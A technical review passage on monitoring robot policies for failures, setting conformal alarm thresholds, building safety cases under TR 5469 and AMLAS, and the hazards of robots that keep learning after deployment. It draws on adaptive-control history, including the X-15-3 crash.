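A monitor runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when something appears to be going wrong. The robot can then stop, hand over to a fallback controller or call for help. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, sort existing monitors for robot policies into four families:

- Some compare the camera image or the policy's internal signals with those from successful runs and react to anything unfamiliar.
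- Others measure uncertainty in the action, for example by sampling several actions from a diffusion policy and checking how much they disagree.
- Classifiers learn from recorded successes and failures.
- Large vision-language models watch the scene and judge whether the task is progressing.

Different monitors miss different failures. A monitor that measures disagreement between a policy's sampled actions can miss an arm that consistently reaches for the wrong place. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore checks for erratic actions and also uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot acts consistently but makes no progress on its task. It detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

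Newer monitors are designed to warn earlier. *ActProbe* (2026) describes one that uses only the policy's action chunks and raises alarms before the failure becomes visible, including on real-robot picking tasks absent from its training. ReAP uses two networks to predict the outcome of a proposed action. The first learns to tell successful from failed runs by their camera images. The second takes the current image and the proposed action, and predicts how the first would represent the scene afterwards. If the predicted scene scores as risky, the monitor can raise the alarm before the arm moves.

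An alarm that counts as early may still come too late. For OpenVLA on a group of long simulated tasks, ReAP's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Liu and colleagues labelled each run only as a success or a failure and did not mark when the failure began. If the arm dropped the object 20% of the way through and then kept moving until time ran out, an alarm at 33% would count as early even though it came after the drop.

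Speed also has to be weighed against accuracy, because a monitor that raised an alarm immediately in every run would have a perfect alarm time but be useless. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left undisturbed, was 77% in the same tests. FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), reached 81% but had an average alarm time of 81%. In the real-robot tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), an older monitor used for comparison left only 40% of successful runs undisturbed.

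### Where to set the alarm

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a batch of successful runs. Engineers record the highest score in each of *N* runs, sort these peaks from low to high and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the peak at position

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 5%, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak seen. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and setting off the alarm. This works for any kind of score, however poor, and needs no failed runs.

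The 5% is an average over all the calibration batches that engineers might have collected. With only 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the batch they collected gives a false-alarm rate above 10%. More calibration runs reduce this risk. Two monitors with a 5% limit each can together cause false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs.

The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Even a monitor that returned random numbers would meet the false-alarm limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones. Failed runs are harder to collect, especially if the failure could hurt somebody.

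The reasoning also fails if conditions change after calibration. New lighting might raise every score above the threshold, or make the camera's view so poor that a real failure scores low. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether using deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration makes monitors more reliable under such changes.

### A test on a surgical robot

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on two simulated tasks and two on a real robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The real robot's tasks were pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt, a small tube. For each task, they trained a policy on demonstrations by one operator and then froze it.

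The monitor learned only from successful demonstrations. It takes four recent camera frames and the next four commands, and scores how plausible the resulting image is. If the gripper closes but the tissue doesn't move, the image doesn't fit the commands, even though it might look ordinary on its own. Conformal calibration on successful runs set the threshold.

The test covered 320 failures of 20 kinds. The policies produced 90 on their own, and the researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper at the wrong moment, freezing the camera image or adding drops of blood to it. The main version of the monitor, using the wrist camera, detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Four versions trained from different random starting points averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms.

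When the researchers replayed recordings of the failures that the monitor had caught, the alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to stop a robot from continuing with a dropped needle. But an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second covers about 25 centimetres in that time, so it would reach a hand 10 centimetres away before the alarm came.

On the handover arm, at one handover a minute, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would cause three unnecessary stops every two hours. Catching 95.6% of failures in time would reduce the rate of unhandled failures by a factor of about 23. This is useful but far from enough to reduce the rate from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a million, which would require detecting 99.9% of failures. To demonstrate that detection rate, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 3,000 representative failures, and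 it would have to catch them all.

Engineers also have to consider whether the policy and the monitor might fail together. If the monitor uses AI, TR 5469 calls for a justification that the two are independent. In the surgical test, both relied on the same pretrained image network. If that network misread a reflection, the policy could make an error and the monitor could fail to detect it.

Even a very good detector doesn't ensure that the robot can recover. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) built a detector that ranked a failed simulated run above a successful one 99.2% of the time. When it raised an alarm, a vision-language model wrote a short corrective instruction for the policy. Success on LIBERO rose only from 97.85% to 98.10%, so most failures remained. A person nearby may only need the robot to stop, provided the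 arm isn't holding something heavy or hot above them.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Each of these methods answers a narrow question, and a manufacturer has to explain how the answers add up. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a way of doing this, called AMLAS, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For the handover arm, they might run as follows:

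1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the arm, the bench and the worker, and decide which safety requirements fall on the learned policy. One might be to keep the gripper away from the worker's face.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as a minimum distance of 30 centimetres in all but one in 1,000 handovers, with the camera up to 5 degrees out of place.
3. **Data.** They show that the demonstrations are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that requirement. They also set aside verification data that the developers of the policy do not see.
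4. **Training.** They justify the type of policy and the training method, and test early versions.
5. **Verification.** They check the finished policy against the measurable requirement, using the protected data, staged trials and any proofs that are feasible.
6. **Deployment.** They install the policy in the arm, check that the earlier assumptions hold there and show how the system copes when the policy is wrong.

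The third stage is difficult. TR 5469 suggests asking whether the data include every hazardous scenario in the risk assessment and the reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough data, and whether the results stay stable when the input changes slightly. Engineers also cannot test each protective measure separately, as they often can in ordinary software, because retraining to reduce one risk can worsen another.

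The safety argument can also rely on both the policy and the rest of the machine. Suppose tests show that the policy makes a dangerous movement at most once in 100 hours, and that the stop circuit misses at most one in 10,000 such movements. If the two fail independently, harm follows at most once in a million hours. Under the 3/*N* rule, the policy needs only 300 hours of testing without a dangerous movement, which ten robots can complete in 30 hours. Most of the required reliability now comes from the stop circuit, for which engineers have reliability data and established methods. The independence claim needs its own evidence, because the policy might make its worst movements in positions where the circuit's sensors have a poor view.

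### Machine learning inside and outside a safety function

TR 5469 offers an example of a classification that depends on where the learned component sits. The table applies it to the arm.

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example on the arm | Learning the scheme allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions in the safety system | A network that recognises a hand and triggers the stop | Before deployment only |
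| A2 | Supports the safety system without making its decisions | A network that reports a dirty safety sensor | Before deployment only |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool that proposes stopping distances | Before deployment only |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A motion policy that changes how often the stop circuit has to act | Before deployment only |
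| D | Cannot affect the safety function because of separation and control | A motion policy isolated from the stop circuit | Before deployment or during operation |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards suffice for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as the testing and monitoring described above. When ISO and IEC published the report, no known methods could reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify using a VLA to decide when the robot should stop. At level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards cover the safety function and the learned component cannot interfere with it.

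The line between C and D matters for a robot that keeps learning, because the scheme allows only learning before deployment at level C. The report's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A motion policy for a robot beside a person will usually do that, even if no cable or software connects it to the stop circuit. On this reading, a handover arm would belong at level C. A manufacturer could argue for level D by designing the stop circuit to handle any number of demands.

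The British standards catalogue still lists TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current, but it only gives guidance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, because existing standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. ISO and IEC cancelled a single-document version, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, in May 2024, and the work now has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, according to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned German adoption. Part 2 will offer guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety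 and AI systems — Part 3*, will give example applications, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

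## What further unpredictability does learning during operation bring?

A robot that learns during operation can surprise people in every way that a robot with a fixed policy can. Learning adds five more ways, some of which give people nearby more warning than others.

### Trying actions with unknown results

Reinforcement learning depends on exploration because a robot can only compare actions it has tried. If the handover arm always approaches from the worker's left, it has no data on how well approaching from the right works.

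Even when a robot explores rarely, the risk accumulates. If an arm makes one handover a minute and tries a new motion in 1% of them, it tries about five in an eight-hour shift. If one new motion in 1,000 would strike the worker's hand, the arm will strike a hand about once in 208 shifts, or roughly once a working year. A teacher can lower the rate of bad trials. Eder and colleagues cite a method by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a person draws the robot's attention to an object and the robot then explores only actions related to it. The robot failed less often with this guidance, but it still had to explore.

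An exploratory reach may start like any other, so the worker may not be able to tell from the motion that the robot is exploring. But the software selects the exploratory action before the arm moves, so designers can make the robot light a lamp first or wait until the worker has stepped away. Robots that learn from demonstrations or corrections don't need to explore on purpose, but the first run of a newly taught motion also has an unknown result.

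### Changes after the last test

If the arm updates its parameters every night, and each version works for one eight-hour shift, then by the 3/*N* rule a shift without a dangerous failure shows only that this version has fewer than about 0.375 dangerous failures an hour. The count of failure-free hours starts again the next morning, unless engineers can limit how much an update changes the arm's behaviour.

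Small updates can add up to a dangerous change even if the software limits the size of each one. Suppose it rejects any update that moves the gripper's path by more than 1 millimetre from the previous night's path. If the gripper stayed 10 centimetres from the worker's face in tests before release, 100 updates that each moved the path 1 millimetre closer could remove that clearance without any being rejected. Comparing each new version with the released one would catch the drift.

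A worker who uses the arm every day would probably not notice a change of 1 millimetre, though a colleague returning from three months' leave might. The manufacturer can announce a large nightly update, but not changes that happen between one handover and the next.

### Loss of earlier skills

Learning something new can damage an old skill, because the same parameters serve many situations. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can happen in a policy with only two parameters. Suppose the arm sets its speed by the rule

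*v* = *b* − *rh*

where *h* is 1 when the camera detects a hand and 0 otherwise. At release, *b* is 400 millimetres per second and *r* is 250, so the arm slows from 400 to 150 when a hand is near.

The worker then spends two weeks on another job while the arm fills boxes alone and earns a reward for speed. Since *h* is 0 throughout, the updates change only *b*. If *b* rises to 700, the arm will move at 450 millimetres per second the next time a hand appears. That is three times as fast as before, although the arm encountered no hands in those two weeks.

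It is harder to trace which situations share parameters in a large network, because it has far more of them. Researchers who retrained a policy on extra camera viewpoints found a similar loss of performance at the original viewpoint because they tested it again. Unless designers schedule such tests for a robot at work, a loss like this will go unnoticed until someone reaches into the tray. That person will have no warning, since the arm has been working faster and without incident.

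### Feedback through people and objects

A robot's behaviour affects which situations it meets next, so a robot that learns during operation shapes its own training data. If one clumsy handover on the left makes the arm avoid that side, it collects no further data there to correct the mistake.

People can strengthen the effect by adjusting to the robot. Suppose the arm reaches slightly faster one day, and the worker leans back to keep clear. Because the sensors record no close approach, the next update raises the speed again. If the speed rose 2% a day, it would double in 35 working days. The worker would probably feel hurried well before then, but the log would show a long run of handovers without a problem.

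Whether a loop like this settles down depends on how strongly the surroundings respond. Suppose the arm should press each bracket into the worker's palm with a force of 10 newtons. After every handover, it compares the measured force with the target and changes its stored end position for the next one. Let *e*(*t*) be the force error at handover *t*. The learning rate η is how far the arm moves its end position for each newton of error, and *g* is how much the force changes for each millimetre of movement. The arm moves by η*e*(*t*), which changes the force by *g*η*e*(*t*), so

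*e*(*t*+1) = (1 − η*g*) *e*(*t*)

With η = 0.5 and a relaxed hand that gives way easily (*g* = 1), the error halves with each handover. With a braced hand (*g* = 5), the multiplier is −1.5, so the error grows by half and changes sign each time. The table shows the force in newtons when the first handover is 4 newtons too weak.

| Handover | Relaxed hand, *g* = 1 | Braced hand, *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
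| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 9.75 | No contact; the arm stops short |

The error shrinks only if η*g* lies between 0 and 2, so at η = 0.5, *g* must be between 0 and 4. Engineers who tested the arm with people whose hands had a *g* between 1 and 3 would have seen it settle every time. The same learning rate would fail with a worker who raises *g* above 4 by resting an elbow on the bench. A stiffer part could have the same effect. If a worker pulls away so sharply that reaching further reduces the force, *g* is negative and the error grows without changing sign.

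The worker gets some warning in this example, because the pushes alternate between weak and hard before the swings become large. Software could also detect errors that alternate in sign and grow. A force limit would cap how hard the arm pushes, but the arm could still swing between pressing too hard and missing the hand.

### Errors that outlast their cause

A sensor error usually affects a fixed policy only while it lasts, unless the robot stores the bad reading in memory. Learning can make the effect outlast the error. If the force sensor reads 2 newtons too low, the arm will settle at a true force of 12 newtons while its log shows 10. After a technician repairs the sensor, further learning will bring the force back to 10 over several handovers. But if the arm keeps separate settings for each worker, someone who uses the bench once a month may still encounter the wrong force weeks after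 the repair.

Mistaken feedback from people can have the same effect, for example when a worker with a backlog approves every fast handover. The worker may feel that the arm is pressing too hard, but an inspector who checks the log will find the force on target.

The damage in the sensor example is limited because the arm learns an offset, a fixed amount to add. A robot may instead learn a gain, the factor by which it multiplies an error to produce a command. A small, persistent sensor error can then raise the gain without limit.

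### Instability in adaptive control

Control engineers identified this problem decades before robots used large neural networks. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation so that a machine's response matches that of a chosen model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such methods stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs depended on assumptions that no physical machine meets. Every machine has unmodelled dynamics, which are fast effects that the designer's equations leave out, such as a flexing arm or motor lag. It also has disturbances that nobody can remove completely, such as hum from the mains supply.

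The controllers they examined multiply the error *e* by a measured signal *w* and add up the product over time to set the gain *k*. A disturbance in the sensor enters both signals. Suppose it makes them oscillate at the same frequency, with *e* = *a* sin(ω*t* + φ) and *w* = *b* + *c* sin(ω*t*). In simplified form, the gain is then

*k*(*t*) = *k*(0) + ∫ *we* d*t* = ½*ac* cos(φ) *t* + constant and oscillating terms

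The first term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. If *a* and *c* are both 0.1 and φ is 0, the gain rises by 0.005 per second, or 18 in an hour. At a high enough gain, the controller excites the unmodelled dynamics. Its corrections then take effect so late that they add to the error, and the machine becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, could cause this instability, as could ordinary commands at certain frequencies.

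Disturbances do not affect whether a fixed linear controller is stable, so engineers can determine its stability without predicting them. An adaptive controller is harder to test because it may be stable with one set of commands and disturbances and unstable with another. The machine can also keep following its commands while the controller's gain rises, so a bystander may see nothing wrong until the machine starts to shake. Software that recorded the gain could show the increase earlier.

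An earlier version with the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) made the stronger claim that the physical system would eventually become unstable. The 1985 paper calls instability likely if engineers use the algorithms exactly as published. It also discusses a possible remedy, varying the commands enough for the controller to learn the right gains. The journal noted that the paper had caused years of debate and followed it with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

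### The crash of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that could fly above most of the atmosphere. The third one built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident that killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

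The MH-96 adjusted only three gains, for pitch, roll and yaw. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. In thin air the control surfaces had little effect, so the gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the same gain produced a much stronger response, as when the handover arm meets a braced hand. The controller had to reduce the gain quickly, but slack in the mechanical linkages delayed this. Large pilot commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation the MH-96 was measuring, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

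Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams later reported a spin, which ended 29 seconds after his report. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

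Investigators agree that the adaptive controller contributed to the accident but disagree about how much. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, but that the electrical disturbance started the accident. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Turning off the MH-96 when he switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillations. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also cite instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions. The 1971 report attributes the accident partly to how engineers had fitted the MH-96 to the existing controls. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so heavy demand in one could leave no control in the other.

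In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky place more weight on the controller's design. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They claim that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely. This goes beyond their evidence, because they chose the type and size of the fault, and their simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they write more cautiously that the interaction between the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

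A single fatal accident is too little evidence to determine how much adaptive control added to the risk. The X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so it would have had about a one in three chance of being the aircraft in that accident even if all three aircraft had been equally safe. The sequence of events supports the narrower conclusion that an adaptive controller can turn a fault elsewhere into a violent motion within seconds.

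NASA found that the pilots usually could not feel when a gain was wrong. They also tended not to notice failed electronic components, partly because the changing gain compensated for them. Similarly, a robot arm that learns to compensate for a worn joint may seem fine to someone working beside it until it can no longer compensate for the wear.

### What later methods repaired

Later researchers changed the rules for updating the gains. *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the assumptions behind the original designs, including that the designer knows how long a command takes to have an effect, a limit on the complexity of the machine's equations, and the direction in which the machine first responds. For the handover arm, the last of these would mean knowing that *g* is positive.

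Rohrs and colleagues discussed varying the commands, which can keep the gains from drifting, but they warned that the method might tolerate only extremely small disturbances. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports that it works if the variation is large compared with the disturbance, but that for some systems and disturbances, certain commands guarantee instability. On the handover arm, varying the commands would also add movement close to the worker.

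Another repair, the σ-modification, continually pulls the learned parameters back towards zero, so that a small persistent error cannot build up forever. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that the machine may respond poorly while it adapts and that some error remains. Designers cannot calculate the limit on that error in advance, because it depends on the parameter that the controller is meant to find. The paper recommends combining other measures instead, including a dead zone, in which the controller ignores small errors, and an update rate that falls as the gain rises.

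Projection keeps the parameters within a range engineers set beforehand. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that this keeps the whole system bounded for any command, even with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the example used by Rohrs and colleagues. The proof covers machines with a single state variable, such as one speed. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) treats machines with more variables, provided that sensors can measure all of them and the machine's equations are linear and do not change over time.

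A robot arm working beside a person meets these conditions poorly. Its equations are nonlinear, its load changes when it picks something up, and no sensor measures how a worker is about to react. A bounded error may also be too large, since an arm that never strays more than 20 centimetres from its path can still hit a hand 10 centimetres from that path. These proofs do not extend to a VLA that updates billions of parameters from camera images.

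### The risk of not adapting

The workplace still changes after the policy is frozen. Suppose the arm's two fingers each press on a 1-kilogram bracket with 12 newtons. Friction can then support 2 × 12 × μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient of the finger pads. With new pads, μ is 0.6 and friction can support 14.4 newtons, which is more than the bracket's weight of 9.8 newtons. Once wear has reduced μ to 0.4, friction can support only 9.6 newtons and the bracket slips, even though the policy is the same one that passed every test with new pads. An arm that learned to grip harder as the pads wore down would keep working.

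Wear can also be dealt with without learning. The operating company could replace the pads on a schedule, or the manufacturer could set a stronger grip from the start. A fixed policy could take a slip sensor as an input and tighten the grip whenever the bracket moves. These remedies work when designers can foresee what will change and measure it. The case for learning is stronger when they can't, for example because tasks change after delivery or each worker moves differently.

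In the force recursion, a fixed policy has η = 0, so an error of 4 newtons with a particular worker stays at 4 newtons. A learning rate of 0.5 removes the error for some workers and makes it grow for others. But if engineers know that *g* always lies between 1 and 5, they can choose η = 0.3, which keeps the multiplier between −0.5 and 0.7, and the error shrinks for everyone. Adaptation reduces risk here because the engineers know how widely people vary and set the learning rate accordingly.

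The X-15 also provides evidence for adaptation. In most phases of flight, pilots rated the adaptive controller about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft, but it did better in thin air. On the return to the atmosphere, it damped oscillations earlier, whereas with fixed gains they often continued until the forces on the aircraft were rising quickly. NASA judged the aircraft with the MH-96 superior for flights out of the atmosphere. The agency has also borrowed ideas from the MH-96 for its Space Launch System rocket, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

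A robot can adapt its caution without changing how it does its task. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied robots that plan their paths using predictions of where a person will walk. A robot with fixed, high confidence in its predictions collided with a person who did something the model had not predicted. Fixed, low confidence kept the robot away from people, but it had to make large detours. A small drone that lowered its confidence when its predictions failed avoided a pedestrian even when she turned unexpectedly.

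This kind of learning carries less risk than changing the whole policy, because it adjusts only how much the robot relies on its predictions. It still takes time, and a plan can fail if it depends on information the robot has not yet gathered. In another of Bajcsy's examples, a robot had to plan around someone who might go straight ahead or turn left. One plan was based on the robot having identified the person's direction by a certain moment, but the robot had not observed the person for long enough, which led to a collision. Bajcsy then calculated the longest time the robot might need to identify the direction, and a plan that allowed for that delay avoided the collision.

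## How do robots learn after deployment today, and with what results?

Experience can change a robot's behaviour within seconds, through a memory of recent attempts, or only when engineers install a retrained policy. Researchers have tried both approaches, and several in between, on real robots. They usually measure how often the robot completes its task. Few have counted the robot's contacts, and those who did counted contacts with objects rather than people.

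### Retraining between releases

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, improves its policies with a method called RECAP, described in *π∗0.6* (2025). The training data include human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections that a person makes during those attempts. Some recordings show mistakes, which plain imitation would copy. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how well an attempt will turn out from a given moment. In simplified form, the rest of the training works as follows:

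1. For each recorded action, calculate the advantage, which is how much the action improved the outlook: *A* = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before). Here *V* is the value function's estimate and *r* is any reward received in between.
2. Label the action positive if *A* is above a threshold, and negative otherwise.
3. Train the VLA on all the recordings with the label as an extra input, so that it learns which actions go with which label.
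4. When the robot goes to work, fix the label to positive.

Suppose the value function estimates a 60% chance of success before the handover arm grips a bracket. A firm grip that raises the estimate to 80% has an advantage of 0.2 and gets a positive label, while a crooked grip that lowers it to 30% gets a negative label. The policy learns from both recordings, but during operation it always receives the positive label.

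A related technique exaggerates the label's effect on the robot's actions. *π∗0.6* warns that exaggerating it too much can push actions to extremes and make the robot aggressive. An engineer could therefore make a robot rougher by changing one setting, without changing any of its parameters.

Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and can cut failure rates by half or more. Robots running the resulting policy made espresso for a full day, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours and assembled boxes for real packaging. In the version published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that failures fell by roughly half on some of the hardest tasks.

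Halving the share of handovers that fail does not reduce the number of failures per hour if the robot also works twice as fast. An arm that makes 60 handovers an hour and drops a bracket in 4% of them drops 2.4 brackets an hour. If it makes 120 handovers an hour and drops a bracket in 2% of them, it still drops 2.4 an hour.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops. Each round of retraining starts from the original pretrained parameters instead of those from the previous round. This makes it harder for small changes to build up, although the new data can still shift the robot's behaviour. The value function runs only during training, so the robot does not use it at work to detect that an attempt is going badly.

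### Learning on the robot with human corrections

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which trains a policy on the physical robot while a person stands ready to take over. The software stores the demonstrations and the person's interventions and learns from them along with the robot's own attempts.

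Methods of this kind usually train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward *Q* of taking an action in a given situation. In a typical form, each stored step moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the situation that followed and *a*′ is the action the policy would choose there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The formula depends on what followed an action and not on who chose it, so the robot can learn from a person's corrections as well as from its own attempts. It can also reuse each step many times, which helps when every attempt takes real time on a real arm.

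*ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a UR5e, a common industrial arm, on five tasks that include precision assembly and handling deformable objects. Training starts with 20 successful demonstrations for each task. The arm then works on its own while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a joystick-like controller. The method adjusts how the critic rates actions close to those the person chose. The researchers measured the arm's success, how much help it needed and how efficiently it worked, none of which records how close it came to the operator.

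*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that collecting enough experience for such updates takes tens of minutes to hours and considerable human effort. The operator also protects the surroundings during training, but reaction time limits this protection, and it ends once the arm works alone. If the operator takes half a second to respond, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 125 millimetres before the correction begins.

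*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several later variants. One uses the uncertainty of a diffusion policy to decide when a person should help, and another, HAPO, uses human interventions to steer VLAs away from unsatisfactory motions. The paper criticizes these methods for making the robot learn the entire task by reinforcement learning. The handover arm would then explore while swinging a bracket across the bench, as well as during the final contact with the worker's hand.

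Reinforcement learning can also damage a VLA. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard updates diverged within 1,000 steps even when the data contained only expert demonstrations. They suspect that the value function misjudged the expert's behaviour. To prevent this, they look up demonstrations that resemble the robot's current situation, add them to each update and treat every action in them as good. On long tasks such as folding a shirt, this stage of training raised success by up to 15 percentage points over imitation alone. A robot that installed its own updates might run a diverged policy that an engineer could have discarded in the laboratory.

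### Learning on board a walking robot

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* describes CogRun, which lets a four-legged robot keep learning in a forest. The robot does all the computing on board, so it can update its policy without a network connection.

A learning component proposes movements 20 times a second, and a separate controller that never learns calculates safe ones 200 times a second. The robot follows the learning component as long as it stays at least 1.2 metres from obstacles and keeps its body within 15 centimetres of its normal height. Outside those limits, the non-learning controller takes over until the robot is back within them. CogRun also stores what that controller did, so that the learning component can imitate it in similar situations. The learned action is a mixture:

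action = (1 − *w*) × (the network's action) + *w* × (the action recalled from the safe controller)

The weight *w* rises as the robot moves away from the middle of its safe range, and *w* reaches 1 at or before the edge. The robot therefore starts behaving cautiously before the safe controller has to intervene.

CogRun completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips along a forest path and never fell or collided. On the other trip, it entered an area too difficult for it to cross safely. Three comparison systems each fell or collided in nine or ten of their 20 trips, even though they also had a high-assurance module to take over from the learning one.

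Twenty trips without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14% per trip, even if the trips are treated as independent, which they probably were not, since each trip affected what the robot did on the next. Trees also do not move, and the experiments included no one walking towards the robot. A person doing so at 1.5 metres per second would cover the 1.2-metre margin in 0.8 seconds.

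### Changing behaviour with fixed parameters

VLRLA, Shi and colleagues' system, changes a robot's behaviour during operation without changing any parameters. It keeps the VLA π0.5 frozen and adds a module with a memory of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The module alters π0.5's internal signals before the model produces an action.

Before release, engineers teach the module to use its memory by training it to predict the actions in sequences of attempts, ordered from poor to good. To predict the later actions, the module has to use what happened in the earlier attempts, and it can then do the same with the robot's own attempts at work. For one set of sequences, a person corrected none of the first attempt, a third of the second, two thirds of the third and all of the last, and the share of successful recordings rose from 35% to 56%, 81% and 93%.

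In one experiment, a Franka arm was instructed to put a power adapter "into the plate" when there were two plates, one green and one yellow. Only one colour earned a reward, and nobody told the robot which. After each attempt, it received a 1 or a 0. Over 44 runs, success rose quickly once the robot had received feedback on its first attempt.

The arm may go to a different plate on the second attempt because a single digit in its memory has changed, even if the camera picture, the instruction and the parameters are the same. An attempt lasted 12 seconds in the training recordings, so such a change could take effect well within a minute. A policy with this kind of memory still counts as learning at run time, even though its parameters are frozen. If a worker at the handover bench pressed the wrong feedback button, the arm might start to approach from the other side on the next handover.

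Testing also becomes harder. If the robot receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each attempt, six attempts can produce 2⁶ = 64 different reward histories. A tester would have to consider all 64 for one scene, and differences in what the robot saw and did would add more cases.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether VLRLA improves with practice at placing fruit in a bowl or on a plate. The unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. With VLRLA, successes rose from 19 on the first attempt to 22, 27 and 28 on the next three. The final lead of seven successes over π0.5 is encouraging, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven if the two were equally good.

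The evidence from simulation is stronger. Across 12 tasks, with 128 variants of each, average success was 50.9% for π0.5, 63.4% for VLRLA and 60.0% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy's parameters. On the six tasks VLRLA had not practised, it scored 60.6% and GRPO scored 60.8%. Measured by success rate, the robot's behaviour therefore changed no less with VLRLA, which keeps the parameters fixed, than with GRPO.

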